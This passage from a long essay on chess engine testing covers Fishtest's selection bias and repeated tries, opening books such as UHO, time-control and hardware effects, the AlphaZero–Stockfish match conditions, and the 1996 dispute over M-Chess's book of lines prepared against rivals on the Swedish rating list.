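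Stopping a match without any such rule is worse. Brausch's *ELO calculations can be confusing* describes a match between two versions of the engine OliThink. After 908 games the newer version was 36 Elo ahead, with an error margin of 18, and a tester in a hurry might have stopped there. It scored 49.9% in the next 2,902 games, and its lead over the whole match fell to 8 Elo.

Judging a passing result also requires knowing how good patches usually are. In *Stockfish Reverts 5 Recent Patches* (Deberger, 2020), Michel Van den Bergh, who works on Fishtest's statistics, wrote that the great majority of submitted patches are at best neutral. An earlier measurement had found that their true gains were roughly normally distributed, with a mean of −1 Elo and a standard deviation of 1 Elo. If that is right, only about 16% of submissions make Stockfish stronger, and about 2% gain more than 1 Elo. A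 measured gain of 3.38 Elo is therefore much more likely to be a small true gain plus some luck than a true gain of 3.38 Elo.

### Selection bias

A simple model shows how much of a measured gain should survive a second test. Suppose that the measured gain M of a patch has three parts:

M = G + H + N

G is the general gain, which the patch would show under any reasonable conditions. H is the extra gain it shows only under this harness, for instance because it suits the test book. N is noise. In this example, all three are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviations of 1, 0.5 and 1 Elo. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for Fishtest. The variance of their sum, M, is 1 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.25.

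The expected general gain for a given M is bM, where b = Var(G)/Var(M). This value of b makes the remainder G − bM uncorrelated with M, because their covariance is Var(G) − b × Var(M) = 0. With normal distributions, uncorrelated means independent, so the remainder's mean is still zero when M is known. The same argument works for the other two parts, so each part's expected share of M is proportional to its variance.

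| Part | Variance | Share of variance | Expected part of a measured +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General gain G | 1 | 44% | 1.33 |
| Harness-specific gain H | 0.25 | 11% | 0.33 |
| Noise N | 1 | 44% | 1.33 |

A retest on the same harness keeps G and H but has new noise, so its expected result is 1.33 + 0.33 = 1.67. A retest on an unrelated harness also replaces H, so the expected result falls to 1.33, and more than half of the measured gain disappears. The first test was unbiased for each patch taken alone, but looking only at the patches that did well introduces a bias.

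Playing more games reduces only the noise. With four times as many games, a patch measured at +3 would have an expected gain of 2.5 on the same harness and 2.0 on a new one. With unlimited games, the expected gain would be 3.0 on the same harness and 2.4 on a new one, and the remaining difference of 0.6 would be due to overfitting to the harness.

The model's assumption that the average patch is neutral is optimistic. If the average general gain is −1, in line with Van den Bergh's figure, the expected general gain of a patch measured at +3 is −1 + 4 × 0.444 = 0.78. The model also assumes normal noise of a fixed size, which isn't accurate for a sequential test because the number of games depends on the results. Neither simplification changes the direction of the bias.

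The overstatement grows when a developer adds up the gains of accepted patches. Suppose the developer in the original model keeps every patch measured above +1.5 Elo. These patches have an average measured gain of 2.29 Elo. The measured gains of ten such patches add up to 22.9 Elo, but if their effects are additive, the expected total is 12.7 on the same harness and 10.2 on a new one.

Selection can also distort the next comparison, because a successful version's score was partly lucky. In *Another testing question*, Kaufman discusses having the successful version play a second set of games before using its score to judge the next change. This removes the "survivor bias" but doubles the games for successful versions. Fishtest avoids the problem because the current Stockfish plays new games in every test.

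### Repeated tries

The error rates apply to one patch tested once, but authors often try several versions of an idea. If a worthless patch passes each stage at most 5% of the time, at most 2.5 in 1,000 such patches pass both (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025). With five independent tries, the chance that at least one passes both stages is at most 1 − 0.9975⁵, or about 12 in 1,000.

These figures are upper limits. The long stage has a higher H0, so a patch worth exactly nothing passes it only 1.2% of the time. This lowers the chance of passing both stages to about 0.6 in 1,000 for one try and 3 in 1,000 for five. The short stage alone is much easier to pass by retrying, since a worthless patch has a 23% chance of passing it at least once in five tries.

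The FAQ sets a general limit of four or five tries per idea, which leaves room to explore a change properly without making a lucky pass too likely. A single try would reject most small but real gains, because a patch truly worth 1 normalised Elo, or about half an ordinary Elo, passes both stages only 9% of the time. With five versions of that quality, the chance that at least one passes is 39%.

Failed patches can also get a second chance in a union, which combines patches that had positive or nearly positive scores in their own tests and sometimes passes as a whole. Two small real gains can be easier to detect together. But an author with ten near misses could form 45 pairs. If every pair were worthless, each had a 2.5 in 1,000 chance of passing, and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 11%. Stockfish therefore allows at most two patches in a union,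 and both must be trivial, such as a changed constant. A patch that adds or removes a feature has to pass alone.

Simplifications, which remove code, have an easier test. Their hypotheses in 2025 were −1.75 and 0.25, so a change could pass without any gain. One patch in the *Stockfish* thread passed its long stage after 485,004 games with a result of −0.18 Elo. By the same formula, a simplification that truly loses 0.5 normalised Elo has about a 46% chance of passing both stages. The developers accept this risk to keep the code simpler, and they require approval before anyone uses the easier test for other patches. A total that counts only patches meant to add strength omits these small losses.

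### Regression tests and the patches of January 2020

Developers can measure total progress by playing the newest version directly against an old one instead of adding up individual results. Andrew Grant, who wrote Ethereal, recommended this in reply to Brausch. OliThink had gained 8 Elo in one step and 12 in the next, but only 8 when the last version played the first. The margins of error were 8 to 10 Elo, so noise alone could explain the difference. Grant pointed out that adding up results also adds up their errors, and that the total is biased upwards if developers count only the changes they kept.

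Stockfish's regression tests match the current development version against a fixed earlier release. According to the FAQ, they mainly measure progress, since the developers consider it very unlikely that a harmful patch gets through. The FAQ also warns that the total gain in a regression test will typically be less than the sum of the estimated gains of the patches accepted since the previous test. It gives the selection of passing patches as one reason, and lists the test book and changes in the volunteers' hardware as other possible causes of a disappointing result. It gives no figure for the usual shortfall.

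Regression tests have sometimes caught harmful patches. In January 2020 one of them showed a loss after several patches had passed as improvements. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200131-1848* (2020), the developers then removed five recent patches one at a time and tested each removal at both time controls. All ten tests passed, and in every one the version without the patch won more games than it lost. Removing all five together also passed, after only 7,829 games and with a measured gain of about 5 Elo. The developers reverted all five, and a new regression test came out neutral. The 5 Elo gain was probably inflated too, because the test that measured it had also stopped early.

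The removal tests suggest that the five patches had never been improvements. This is a simpler explanation than the one Deberger raised, that small, independent improvements might not add up. A poster called lucasart blamed widespread "p-hacking", meaning retrying until something passes, and argued that the short stage had become so lenient that it filtered out almost nothing.

Uri Blass explained in *Maximum ELO gain per test game played?* that the short stage used lower hypotheses so that patches that help mainly at long time controls had a better chance of reaching the second stage. But the lower hypotheses also let more patches pass by luck. After the reverts, the developers decided to make the tests stricter.

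### The gains between releases

Although accepted gains are overstated, Stockfish's gains between major versions are too large for noise to explain. In January 2026, the Stockfish project announced version 18, reporting a gain of up to 46 Elo over version 17 and four times as many game pairs won as lost. A regression test shortly before that release had measured 44.76 Elo with a margin of 1.3, according to *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* (2025). For version 19, the project reported a gain of up to 44 Elo and more than three times as many pairs won as lost.

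These matches are also much better evidence than the sum of the gains measured for accepted patches. They use new games, so the luck that helped individual patches pass does not carry over. The phrase "up to" suggests that the developers chose the most favourable of several results, but the regression tests around that time differed by only a few Elo.

However, new games do not remove harness-specific gains. The matches behind the headline figures pitted one version of Stockfish against another on Fishtest, so they measure G + H, not G alone. With the model's illustrative standard deviations, four-fifths of the gain, or about 37 of the 46 Elo, would carry over to an unrelated harness. The true proportion could be higher or lower, and developers can find it only by playing under other conditions.

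## Starting positions, time limits and hardware

A patch passes Fishtest by scoring well from one kind of starting position, at two time limits, and on whatever machines the volunteers own. Changing any of these conditions can change the size of a gain and sometimes turn it into a loss, so which patches get into the engine depends partly on the test conditions.

### Balanced openings and UHO

Strong engines seldom lose from a balanced position. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), an online tournament for chess engines, warns in its openings FAQ that closely matched engines with plenty of time would draw nearly 90% of their games from unbiased openings. When two engines play the same opening twice, swapping colours, and draw both games, the tester learns almost nothing about which engine is better.

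Many testers now use Unbalanced Human Openings (UHO), which the tester Stefan Pohl introduced. The positions come from games between people, and White stands better in all of them. In the forum thread *Strategies for Testing with UHO Openings and Bullet Time Controls* (Modern Times, Pohl and supernova, 2025), Pohl says that Stockfish's developers have built a much bigger set of their own, mostly from games on the website Lichess.

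The positions are meant to lie near the border between a draw and a win. A slightly stronger engine may win with White and draw with Black, and so win the pair 1½–½. From a balanced opening, the same two engines would probably draw both games.

Stockfish's *Useful data* gives results for version 17 against version 14 on a UHO book and a balanced book, with 35,840 game pairs for each combination of book and time control.

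| Clock | Book | Elo gap | Tied pairs | Game-pair Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Balanced | 108 | 45% | 155 |
| Short | UHO | 165 | 18% | 185 |
| Long | Balanced | 72 | 62% | 205 |
| Long | UHO | 164 | 15% | 221 |

The last column is a measure that Stockfish's developers describe as nearly independent of the book:

game-pair Elo = 100 × log₁₀((2a + b) / (2c + d))

Here a is the number of pairs version 17 won 2–0, b is the number it won 1½–½, and c and d count the same results for version 14. Tied pairs are not counted. At the long time limit, the ordinary Elo gap is more than twice as large with UHO, but game-pair Elo is only 8% larger. Most of the extra gap therefore comes from fewer tied pairs.

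Openings can produce decisive games without favouring one side. Pohl (2025) describes a 2019 test in which Stockfish 10, Houdini 6 and Komodo 12 played each other on four sets of openings. With an eight-move set from Stockfish's own test framework, 61% of games were drawn and the top-rated engine finished 114 Elo above the lowest-rated. With a set called Drawkiller balanced, whose positions were all within a tenth of a pawn of equality, 38% of games were drawn and the gap was 204 Elo. Each rating had an error margin of 11 Elo.

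### Patches that suit the book

According to the Fishtest FAQ, a patch is more likely to pass if it does well with the current test book, and its gain may be smaller with another book. This selection bias makes it hard to compare books by playing a new version against an old one. The new version contains patches that passed with the current book, so it tends to win by more with that book, which makes the book look better at detecting progress than it is. The FAQ says this effect "has been shown to exist several times" but gives no figures for its size.

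The recommended remedy is to play one version against itself and give one side more time, so that the extra time is the only difference between them. The FAQ suggests 60,000 games with time odds of 30%. Larger odds would move the match too far from normal testing conditions, while smaller odds would require too many games to separate the books. The better book produces the larger gap in normalised Elo between the two sides. If one book shows a gap of 40 and another a gap of 30, the second needs (40/30)², or about 1.8, times as many games for the same certainty. By this test, unbalanced books are clearly better than balanced ones.

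The procedure finds the opening book that detects extra thinking time most efficiently. It doesn't test whether the book's positions resemble those where people want the engine to be strong, or whether the book also detects patches that improve the engine in other ways.

The matches between Stockfish versions 17 and 14 may contain an example of the bias. When the developers gave version 14 six times as long on the short clock, version 17 won by 7.5 Elo on the UHO book and lost by 4.9 on the balanced one, with error margins of about 1.3 and 0.9, calculated from the pair counts. A compressed scale can shrink a lead but can't turn it into a loss, so version 17 really was relatively better on UHO in these games.

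Selection on UHO books could explain this, but so could extra time helping more in one kind of position than in the other. The long games give little evidence of a general bias, since the two books differed by only about 2 points of game-pair Elo when version 14 had four, six or eight times as long.

The choice of opening book can also change which version appears to have made the most progress. Stockfish's developers tested versions 7 through 15 in very fast games with three books. Version 12, the first with a neural network, gained 174, 217 and 174 Elo over version 11. Version 15 gained 74, 50 and 42 Elo over version 14. Each figure has a margin of error of about 6 Elo. The second book shows a larger gain than the first for version 12 but a smaller one for version 15, which is hard to explain if the books differ only in how far they spread the ratings.

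### Positions that may be too lopsided

A position can also be so unbalanced that White wins whichever engine plays White. PavelChess tested this in *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions* by playing two copies of Stockfish against each other, one limited to 200,000 positions per move and the other to 100,000. The copy with the higher limit won 416 games, lost 122 and drew 462.

The 1,000 games covered 500 starting positions, so the stronger copy lost a game from about a quarter of them. PavelChess argued that a patch worth 0.5 to 2 Elo can't save positions that even a doubled search can't save, and suggested removing them from the book.

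One reply from the project said that the developers were already tracking how sharp the positions were and might filter some out, but saw no urgent need for a change. Another invited PavelChess to make an improved book and test it with the time-odds procedure.

The objection is mainly about efficiency. If White wins both games, the pair is tied, so such positions waste computing time without biasing the result. Balanced books waste time too, since 62% of pairs in the long games between versions 17 and 14 were tied. Despite the lost games, the copy with more search still scored 64.7%, a lead of about 105 Elo. Some of the starting positions may be defensible for an engine that searches more than 200,000 positions per move.

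### The same engines on different openings

Rating lists offer a rougher comparison of openings because the lists also differ in other ways. The table shows Stockfish's lead over Torch, Chess.com's engine, using ratings that Modern Times and colleagues discussed and the lists in Banks, *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (27th December)*. The error margins assume that the errors in the two ratings are independent.

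| List | Starting positions | Versions | Stockfish's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pohl, April 2025 | UHO | Stockfish 17.1, Torch 3.1 | 54 ± 6 |
| CCRL blitz, April 2025 | Fairly balanced | Stockfish 17.1, Torch 2 | 14 ± 22 |
| CCRL, December 2025 | Fischer Random | Stockfish 17.1, Torch 4 | −9 ± 14 |
| CCRL, October 2025 | Chess324 | Stockfish 17.1, Torch 4 | −8 ± 8 |
| CCRL, November 2025 | Double Fischer Random | Stockfish 17.1, Torch 3 | 11 ± 24 |

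Fischer Random Chess shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, in the same order for both sides. Double Fischer Random shuffles each side separately. Chess324 does too, but leaves the kings and rooks on their usual squares.

A poster in the thread cited the first two rows as evidence that UHO exaggerates Stockfish's lead. Modern Times concluded instead that balanced openings can no longer separate the top engines. Andrew Grant pointed out that the lists differ in much more than their openings. For example, CCRL tested an older Torch, ran both engines on eight cores, and used a rating program that tends to put top engines closer together.

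Comparing the same versions removes one of these differences. In August 2025, Stockfish 17.1 scored 67.1% on Pohl's UHO list and Torch 4 scored 61.5%, a lead of about 40 Elo for Stockfish. Pohl estimates that UHO roughly doubles the distances between engines, which suggests a lead of about 20 Elo from ordinary openings. In Chess324, however, Torch 4 was slightly ahead.

Part of Stockfish's lead may therefore depend on the standard starting arrangement, from which all UHO positions come. But Torch may be better at shuffled positions, and the clocks, hardware and rating programs still differ. According to the Stockfish 18 announcement, the engine also improved in Fischer Random.

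Pohl doubts that openings distort rankings. In another 2019 test, seven engines finished in the same order on eight sets of openings. This is good evidence for engines far apart in strength, but Fishtest is used to test patches worth one or two Elo. Pohl also split his UHO results by colour and found almost the same ranking with White as with Black. But both halves started from UHO positions, so they can't show whether balanced positions would produce the same ranking.

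### How TCEC chooses its openings

At TCEC, people choose the starting positions. The organisers want variety for the audience and a champion that can handle many kinds of opening, including ones it would avoid. When leading engines chose their own openings in a 100-game trial, 88% of the games fell into five categories.

According to the TCEC FAQ, Nelson Hernandez selects the positions for the four leagues and Jeroen Noomen selects those for the Superfinal, the match that decides the title. Engines play each position from both sides. The lower leagues use opening books without a deliberate bias, because differences in strength and shorter time limits already produce enough decisive games. Hernandez prefers positions that traditional engines evaluate at 0.40 to 0.65 pawns for one side in League 1, and 0.50 to 0.80 in the Premier League. Noomen sometimes selects positions evaluated at more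 than a full pawn.

Noomen says he wants 65 to 80% of Superfinal games to be draws. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists 81 draws in the 100 games of season 14, which ended in 2019. Season 28 had 43 draws and season 29, which ended in April 2026, had 36, both far below the FAQ's target.

The leagues draw positions at random from books that stay the same from season to season, while the Superfinal uses 50 new positions each time. A developer could collect league positions from past games and tune an engine on them, but couldn't do this for the next Superfinal. Even with new positions, an engine can still become specialised in sharp, unbalanced openings in general.

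Even a carefully selected book may favour the engine used to select its positions. Posters in BB+'s forum thread *"Neutral book" bias?* discuss the years around 2006 to 2010, when most makers of test books checked their positions with the engine Rybka. Robert Hyatt gave his own program, Cray Blitz, as an example of the risk. It searched deeper than its rivals and rated some pawn-sacrifice openings as roughly equal. A book based on its evaluations would have included these openings, and Cray Blitz would have beaten the other programs in them. Others replied that the makers had used Rybka only to remove positions that were clearly better for one side. Nobody in the thread had measured the effect, and Hyatt thought it was hard to judge whether it had occurred.

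### Time limits

A patch that speeds up the engine helps more in fast games. According to Stockfish's measurements, each 1% of extra speed adds about 2.1 Elo at Fishtest's short time control and 1.4 at the long one, for speedups below about 5%. One reason is that each extra level of search depth adds less strength. Stockfish gained 162 Elo by searching to depth 10 instead of 9, but only 52 by searching to depth 18 instead of 17.

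On these figures, a patch can also fail in short games and help in long ones. Suppose a patch improves the evaluation enough to add 3.5 Elo at either time limit when the engine searches the same number of positions, but makes the engine 2% slower. The slowdown takes away 4.2 Elo in short games and 2.9 in long ones, so the patch loses 0.7 Elo overall in short games and gains 0.6 in long ones.

Stockfish accepted a patch of this kind in August 2026. The patch replaced the neural network with one that took less time to train and evaluated positions better, but ran more slowly. The Elo figures below are calculated from the results in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026).

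| Clock | Games | Elo | 95% margin, ignoring the stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 376,800 | −0.6 | ±0.6 |
| Long | 288,570 | +0.4 | ±0.6 |
| Very long | 139,242 | +1.0 | ±0.8 |
| Longest | 71,720 | +1.7 | ±1.1 |

The network failed its short test, even though that test required only that it not be clearly worse. The developers then repeated the short test with a limit on positions searched instead of time, so that the network's slower speed no longer counted against it, and it passed after 22,812 games. The stopping rules probably exaggerate the differences in the table, since they also make failing tests look worse. But the result with the position limit supports the developers' explanation. If they had required a pass in short games, they would have rejected a network that was better in long ones.

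Search parameters can behave in the same way. A rule that skips unpromising branches saves time in a fast game, but in a slow game it might skip something useful that the engine had time to find. According to a comment in Stockfish's source code, certain search values have "proven non-linear scaling", and developers optimised them in games of three minutes plus 1.8 seconds per move or longer. Short games would be a poor test of changes to these values.

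Gains don't always shrink with more time. In matches of 40,000 games, Stockfish 9 beat Stockfish 8 by 58 Elo on the short clock and 69 on the long one, with error margins of about 2. Version 10's lead over version 9 fell from 71 on the short clock to 66 on the long one. Stockfish's developers also estimate that version 14 needs about six times as much time as version 17 to play level with it on the short clock, and about 16 times as much on the long one. If version 17's improvements were specialised for fast games, the second multiple should have been smaller.

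In *VLTC Stockfish testing*, Pohl (2026) compared Stockfish versions 18 and 19 at a much slower time control of 30 minutes per engine plus five seconds per move. Version 19 finished 30 Elo above version 18, with a margin of error of about 9, whereas the project had announced a gain of up to 44. Pohl also used UHO openings, so the test book is unlikely to account for much of the difference.

The slower clock produced many draws, with 63% of the 27,000 games drawn and Black winning only 40 games. Draws narrow rating differences, so the smaller gain is weak evidence that the patches work less well in slow games, but it is a better estimate of the advantage a user would see under those conditions.

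### Hardware

The AVX-512 instructions on some processors handle many numbers at once, which speeds up a neural network more than a handcrafted evaluation. The Fishtest FAQ warns that regression tests of a neural version against version 11, which had no network, depend heavily on the volunteers' machines. The measured gain rises when a large group of AVX-512 machines joins and falls when they leave, even if the engine's code has not changed.

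Such speed differences can have a large effect. When Stockfish's developers stopped the engine from updating its network incrementally, it ran 46% slower and lost about 68 Elo (±9.5) at the long time control. The speed difference between two modern processors is usually much smaller, but a change of less than 1% can determine whether a patch worth 1 Elo passes or fails.

Since version 19, a single Stockfish program file detects the processor and runs the fastest code for it. This prevents testers from choosing the wrong file, but a patch that enlarges the network can still be worthwhile on one machine and too slow on another.

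The amount of memory an engine needs depends on the time limit. Engines store positions they have already examined in a hash table so that they don't have to search them again. With one minute plus 0.6 seconds per move, version 15.1 played about as well with 16 MB as with 64 MB. With four times as much time, using 16 MB instead of 256 MB lowered its rating by 21 ± 7 Elo, because the longer searches filled the table. A tester who lengthens the games without adding memory therefore changes both the thinking time and how full the table gets.

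More cores can also change a result. The 44.8 Elo gain in the regression test shortly before version 18 came from games on one core. *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* reports a gain of 40.5 Elo for the same development version on eight cores, again with a margin of 1.3. The smaller gain may again reflect compression, since eight cores search more in the same time.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

In December 2017, DeepMind reported that AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish 8 by 28 wins to none, with 72 draws. This is a score of 64%, or a lead of 100 Elo with a margin of error of about 33. Many chess programmers and players accepted that AlphaZero was very strong but objected to the conditions of the match.

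In *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*, Pineta quotes Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, who called the result "not particularly meaningful". One objection was to the fixed time of one minute per move. Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making the engine recognise critical moments and spend more time on them, and the fixed time made this useless.

Romstad also criticised Stockfish's settings, and chess24 summarises complaints about the unusual number of cores and the small hash table. At its reported speed, Stockfish examined about 4.2 billion positions in a minute, far more than its 1 GB hash table could store. Stockfish's later measurements suggest that an overfull table can weaken the engine by tens of Elo, but they come from single-threaded games and can't be applied directly to this match.

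Stockfish also had to play without an opening book. In Klein's *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*, the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura called the match "dishonest" for this reason, although he thought AlphaZero would still have won, but by a smaller margin. Larry Kaufman, who worked on the engine Komodo, argued that AlphaZero had in effect built its own opening book during training, so a fairer opponent would have had one too. The 2017 paper partly answers this objection, because it also reports 100-game matches from each of the 12 most popular human openings. AlphaZero won all 12 matches.

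DeepMind published a much broader set of tests a year later in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues). In the main match, each engine had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, so Stockfish could manage its own time. Stockfish ran on 44 cores, as at TCEC. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) reports that it also had a 32 GB hash table and access to endgame tables.

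AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. This is a lead of 52 Elo, give or take about 8, which is roughly half the earlier figure. The better conditions for Stockfish may explain part of the drop. But AlphaZero had also been retrained, and the slower games produced more draws, so we can't tell from the two matches how much Stockfish's original settings had weakened it.

In further matches, AlphaZero won from common human openings and from the positions used at TCEC in 2016, and it also beat a development version of Stockfish from January 2018. These results make it very unlikely that AlphaZero's superiority over the Stockfish of that time depended on one time limit, one Stockfish version or one set of openings.

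Hardware was harder to equalise because no single machine would have suited both engines. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised processors, called TPUs, which Stockfish couldn't use, and AlphaZero was not designed to run on ordinary processor cores alone. Matches with unequal time partly make up for this, because giving AlphaZero less time has much the same effect as giving it slower hardware. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, and Pete reports that Stockfish came out ahead only when it had 30 times as long.

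AlphaZero also won against a Stockfish with a strong opening book, but lost more games than in the main match. Silver and colleagues had added some randomness to AlphaZero's opening moves so that it wouldn't repeat the same games, and they note that this also led to more losses. The results therefore don't show how many of the extra losses were due to Stockfish's book and how many to the randomness.

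## Opening lines prepared against rivals on a rating list

Some of Stockfish's defenders complained in 2017 that it had to face AlphaZero without an opening book. Programs on the Swedish rating list of the 1990s did use their own books, so the ratings measured the book along with the engine. A developer could gain rating points by filling the book with lines that beat particular rivals. In October 1996 Ed Schröder, who wrote the program Rebel, accused the makers of the competing program M-Chess Pro 5 of doing this.

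### The Swedish list and its readers

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) usually tested programs in 20-game matches. By September 1996 its list covered 50,990 games by 156 combinations of program and hardware. The *rec.games.chess.computer FAQ* (Pribut, 1995) reprints a statement in which the association says it has no commercial interests and insists that anyone quoting its ratings also give the number of games and the margin of error.

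Chess programs cost around $100, and few buyers could compare them at home. A reader who joined the dispute asked how consumers were supposed to judge programs except by looking at tables. Years later, a poster in the thread *In case you missed it*, in which Corbit also took part, recalled that the list had directly affected sales of commercial programs. Neither discussion includes sales figures, but a small rating gain could change a program's place on the list. In September 1996, only 32 points separated first from eighth, and each rating had a margin of error of nearly 30 points.

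Two SSDF practices made prepared lines more valuable. The testers kept using old versions of programs as opponents for new ones, and they counted every game, even one that repeated an earlier game move for move.

### How to store a refutation

Because a program doesn't change after its release, a book author can buy a rival program, run it at the list's time limit, and play an opening against it until its search makes a serious mistake. The author then works out the refutation and stores the whole line, including the mistake. When the two programs play each other for the list, the rival will often reach the same position, think for about as long, and make the same mistake.

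Schröder (1996) says in *The MCHESS5 computer killer book* that Sandro Necchi, who wrote M-Chess's opening book, described this method to Jeroen Noomen, who wrote Rebel's, at a tournament in 1994. Necchi denied it and said he prepared the book more with human players in mind. Marty Hirsch, who wrote M-Chess, also denied hunting for other programs' mistakes and said the book contained only lines he and Necchi believed to be objectively strong.

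Schröder's main example is a game that M-Chess won against Genius 3. It began 1.e4 e5 2.Bc4 Nf6 3.d4 exd4 4.Nf3, and Genius took a second pawn with 4...Nxe4. M-Chess won one back with 5.Qxd4. Genius retreated its knight to f6. Over the next six moves, M-Chess castled queenside and put its queen on h4, its bishops on g5 and d3, a knight on c3 and a rook on e1. Genius placed its bishops on e7 and e6 and attacked the bishop on g5 by pushing a pawn to h6. White was a pawn down, but its queen and both bishops pointed towards Black's kingside. Genius still castled kingside with 11...O-O, which loses.

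M-Chess replied 12.Bxh6. If Black takes the bishop, White's queen recaptures on h6, next to the king, with the other bishop aimed at h7. Genius played 12...Ne4 instead. After 13.Qh5 g6 14.Qe5 Bf6 15.Qf4, Genius took a knight on c3, and M-Chess gave up a rook for the bishop on e6. Genius recaptured with its pawn, and the game continued 17.Qg4 g5 18.Nxg5 Kh8 19.Qh5. M-Chess followed its book until move 19, when it announced a forced mate. The mate came on move 27, so M-Chess's own search only had to finish a game that was already won when it left the book.

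Schröder argued that 11...O-O was not opening theory and that even a weak club player would avoid it. A book written for people might still include the refutation of a natural-looking mistake. But he reported that Rebel 6 and Hiarcs 3 also castled there, and M-Chess left its book with a winning position in many other games from his matches.

### Schröder's matches

Schröder ran the matches on two identical 90 MHz Pentium computers, at SSDF's time limit of 40 moves in two hours. For each game he noted the move at which M-Chess left its opening book and its first evaluation after that, in pawns. M-Chess was rated 2418 on the Swedish list.

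| Opponent | Rating | M-Chess's score | M-Chess's evaluation on leaving its book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genius 3 | 2420 | 7.5–2.5 | above +3 or a forced mate in 7 of 10 games |
| Rebel 6 | 2415 | 13–1 | above +7 or a forced mate in 6 of 14 games |
| Hiarcs 3 | 2380 | 19–0 | above +7 in 14 of 19 games |

Taken at face value, a score of 13–1 means a lead of 400 × log₁₀(13), or about 446 Elo, over a program with almost the same rating. A score of 19–0 doesn't correspond to any finite lead. Schröder later explained that the 19–0 score covered only the games in which M-Chess had White.

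The evaluations suggest that the book decided many of these games. M-Chess scored 6.5 points in the seven Genius games where it left its book more than three pawns ahead or with a forced mate, but only one point in the other three. The Rebel match is less clear, because M-Chess also scored seven points in the eight games where it left its book with an advantage of at most a pawn and a half.

Many of the games were also repeats. The 19 Hiarcs games have only nine distinct combinations of book-exit move and evaluation. In six games, M-Chess left its book on move 35 with an evaluation of +7.33, and in four others it left on move 25 with +8.53. If two programs play the same moves again, the second game adds almost no information about which is stronger.

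If M-Chess beats Hiarcs with probability p in each of n independent games, it wins them all with probability pⁿ, which is 5% for n = 19 and p = 0.854. Nineteen independent wins would therefore be good evidence of a lead of at least 307 Elo. For nine wins, the figure is 161 Elo. Schröder himself counted 17 of the 19 games as doubles, leaving a score of 2–0, perhaps because he used a looser definition. If there were no draws, a program 216 Elo weaker than its opponent would still win two games in a row 5% of the time.

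Schröder suggested that SSDF stop counting repeated games. Göran Grottling, who had started the list, replied that programs repeat their losses too. He argued that if half the games were repeats, removing them would turn 12–8 into 6–4, which would widen the margin of error without changing the rating. This is correct if wins and losses repeat equally often, but in Schröder's matches every combination that occurred more than once came from games M-Chess won.

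Even so, removing the repeats would not have solved the problem, because the book contained many winning lines. Counting each combination once changes the combined score of the three matches from 39.5–3.5 to 22.5–3.5, which is still 87%. Urban Koistinen, another participant, pointed out that a program could also get around a rule against counting repeats by adding some randomness to its play once it was winning easily.

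### Results from the Swedish testers

Schröder sold a competing program, so his matches are not independent evidence. But he posted the games for others to check, and SSDF's own results broadly agree with his. Mark Uniacke, who wrote Hiarcs and was also a competitor, noted that M-Chess had beaten Hiarcs 3 by 16.5–3.5 on the list but lost to Hiarcs 4 by 6.5–13.5. He said Hiarcs 4 had a larger and more varied book. The same pattern appears in SSDF's results for the other two rivals, all on 90 MHz Pentiums.

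| Rival | Older version (rating) | M-Chess's score | Newer version (rating) | M-Chess's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genius | 3 (2420) | 13–7 | 4 (2409) | 10–10 |
| Rebel | 6 (2415) | 16–4 | 7 (2412) | 8.5–11.5 |
| Hiarcs | 3 (2380) | 16.5–3.5 | 4 (2392) | 6.5–13.5 |
| Total | average 2405 | 45.5–14.5 | average 2404 | 25–35 |

M-Chess scored 76% against the older versions, which according to Uniacke were its main rivals when it came out, and 42% against the newer ones. That is a difference of more than 250 Elo, although the two groups of opponents had practically the same average rating. Repeated games make the totals less precise than they look, but chance is unlikely to explain a large drop against all three rivals. Stored lines that worked only against the older versions would explain it well.

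### The effect on M-Chess's rating

The dispute had begun when Hirsch claimed that preparation against commercial rivals mattered "not as much as one might expect", because an SSDF rating came from hundreds of games against at least twenty opponents. Schröder answered that such preparation was worth at least 100 Elo.

Grottling tested this by recalculating the list without M-Chess's 170 games against Genius 2, Genius 3, Rebel 6 and Hiarcs 3. M-Chess fell from 2418 to 2386 and from second place to ninth. He concluded that the prepared lines had gained it 32 points so far. He added that programmers had been preparing such lines for more than ten years. In an earlier case, a computer made by Fidelity had several prepared lines against one made by Novag, and they affected its rating by only 5 to 10 points after more than 500 games.

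The recalculation supports Hirsch's point about dilution. The 170 games were 24% of M-Chess's 699, so a gain of 32 Elo overall corresponds to roughly 130 Elo in each of those games. To gain 100 Elo overall, M-Chess would have needed more than 400 Elo in each of them, or lines that also worked against many other programs. Schröder believed its lines did work that widely, so he thought 32 was too low. But the book clearly didn't work against every program, since M-Chess lost 6–14 to both Nimzo 3 and WChess on Pentiums.

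The figure of 32 could also be too high. Any program's rating falls if someone removes the opponents it did best against, and Grottling noted that he could split Rebel 8's results into good and bad groups and get quite different ratings. The best available estimate is about 30 Elo, and there is no good evidence for 100.

Grottling described 32 points as almost within the margin of error. But more games against the same old versions would not have removed the advantage, and the ratings on the list were so close that 32 points was enough to gain seven places.

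### Is preparation part of chess?

Several participants saw nothing wrong with M-Chess's book. Kevin Begley argued that human players had always prepared for their opponents, and that a program that fell into an opening trap had shown a real weakness. Anders Thulin added that a trap works only if the opponent steps into it, and that all wins count equally in Elo.

Schröder replied that human players can defend themselves by changing their openings, whereas old versions of programs would lose the same games repeatedly. Robert Hyatt, who wrote Crafty, had himself prepared to win tournaments, but he distinguished this from preparing to improve a rating that helps sell a program. In a tournament, the opponent's team can prepare too. Hirsch said the Genius team had done so for a championship playoff in Paderborn, where M-Chess won even though it left its opening book on move 11 and Genius followed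 its own until move 22.

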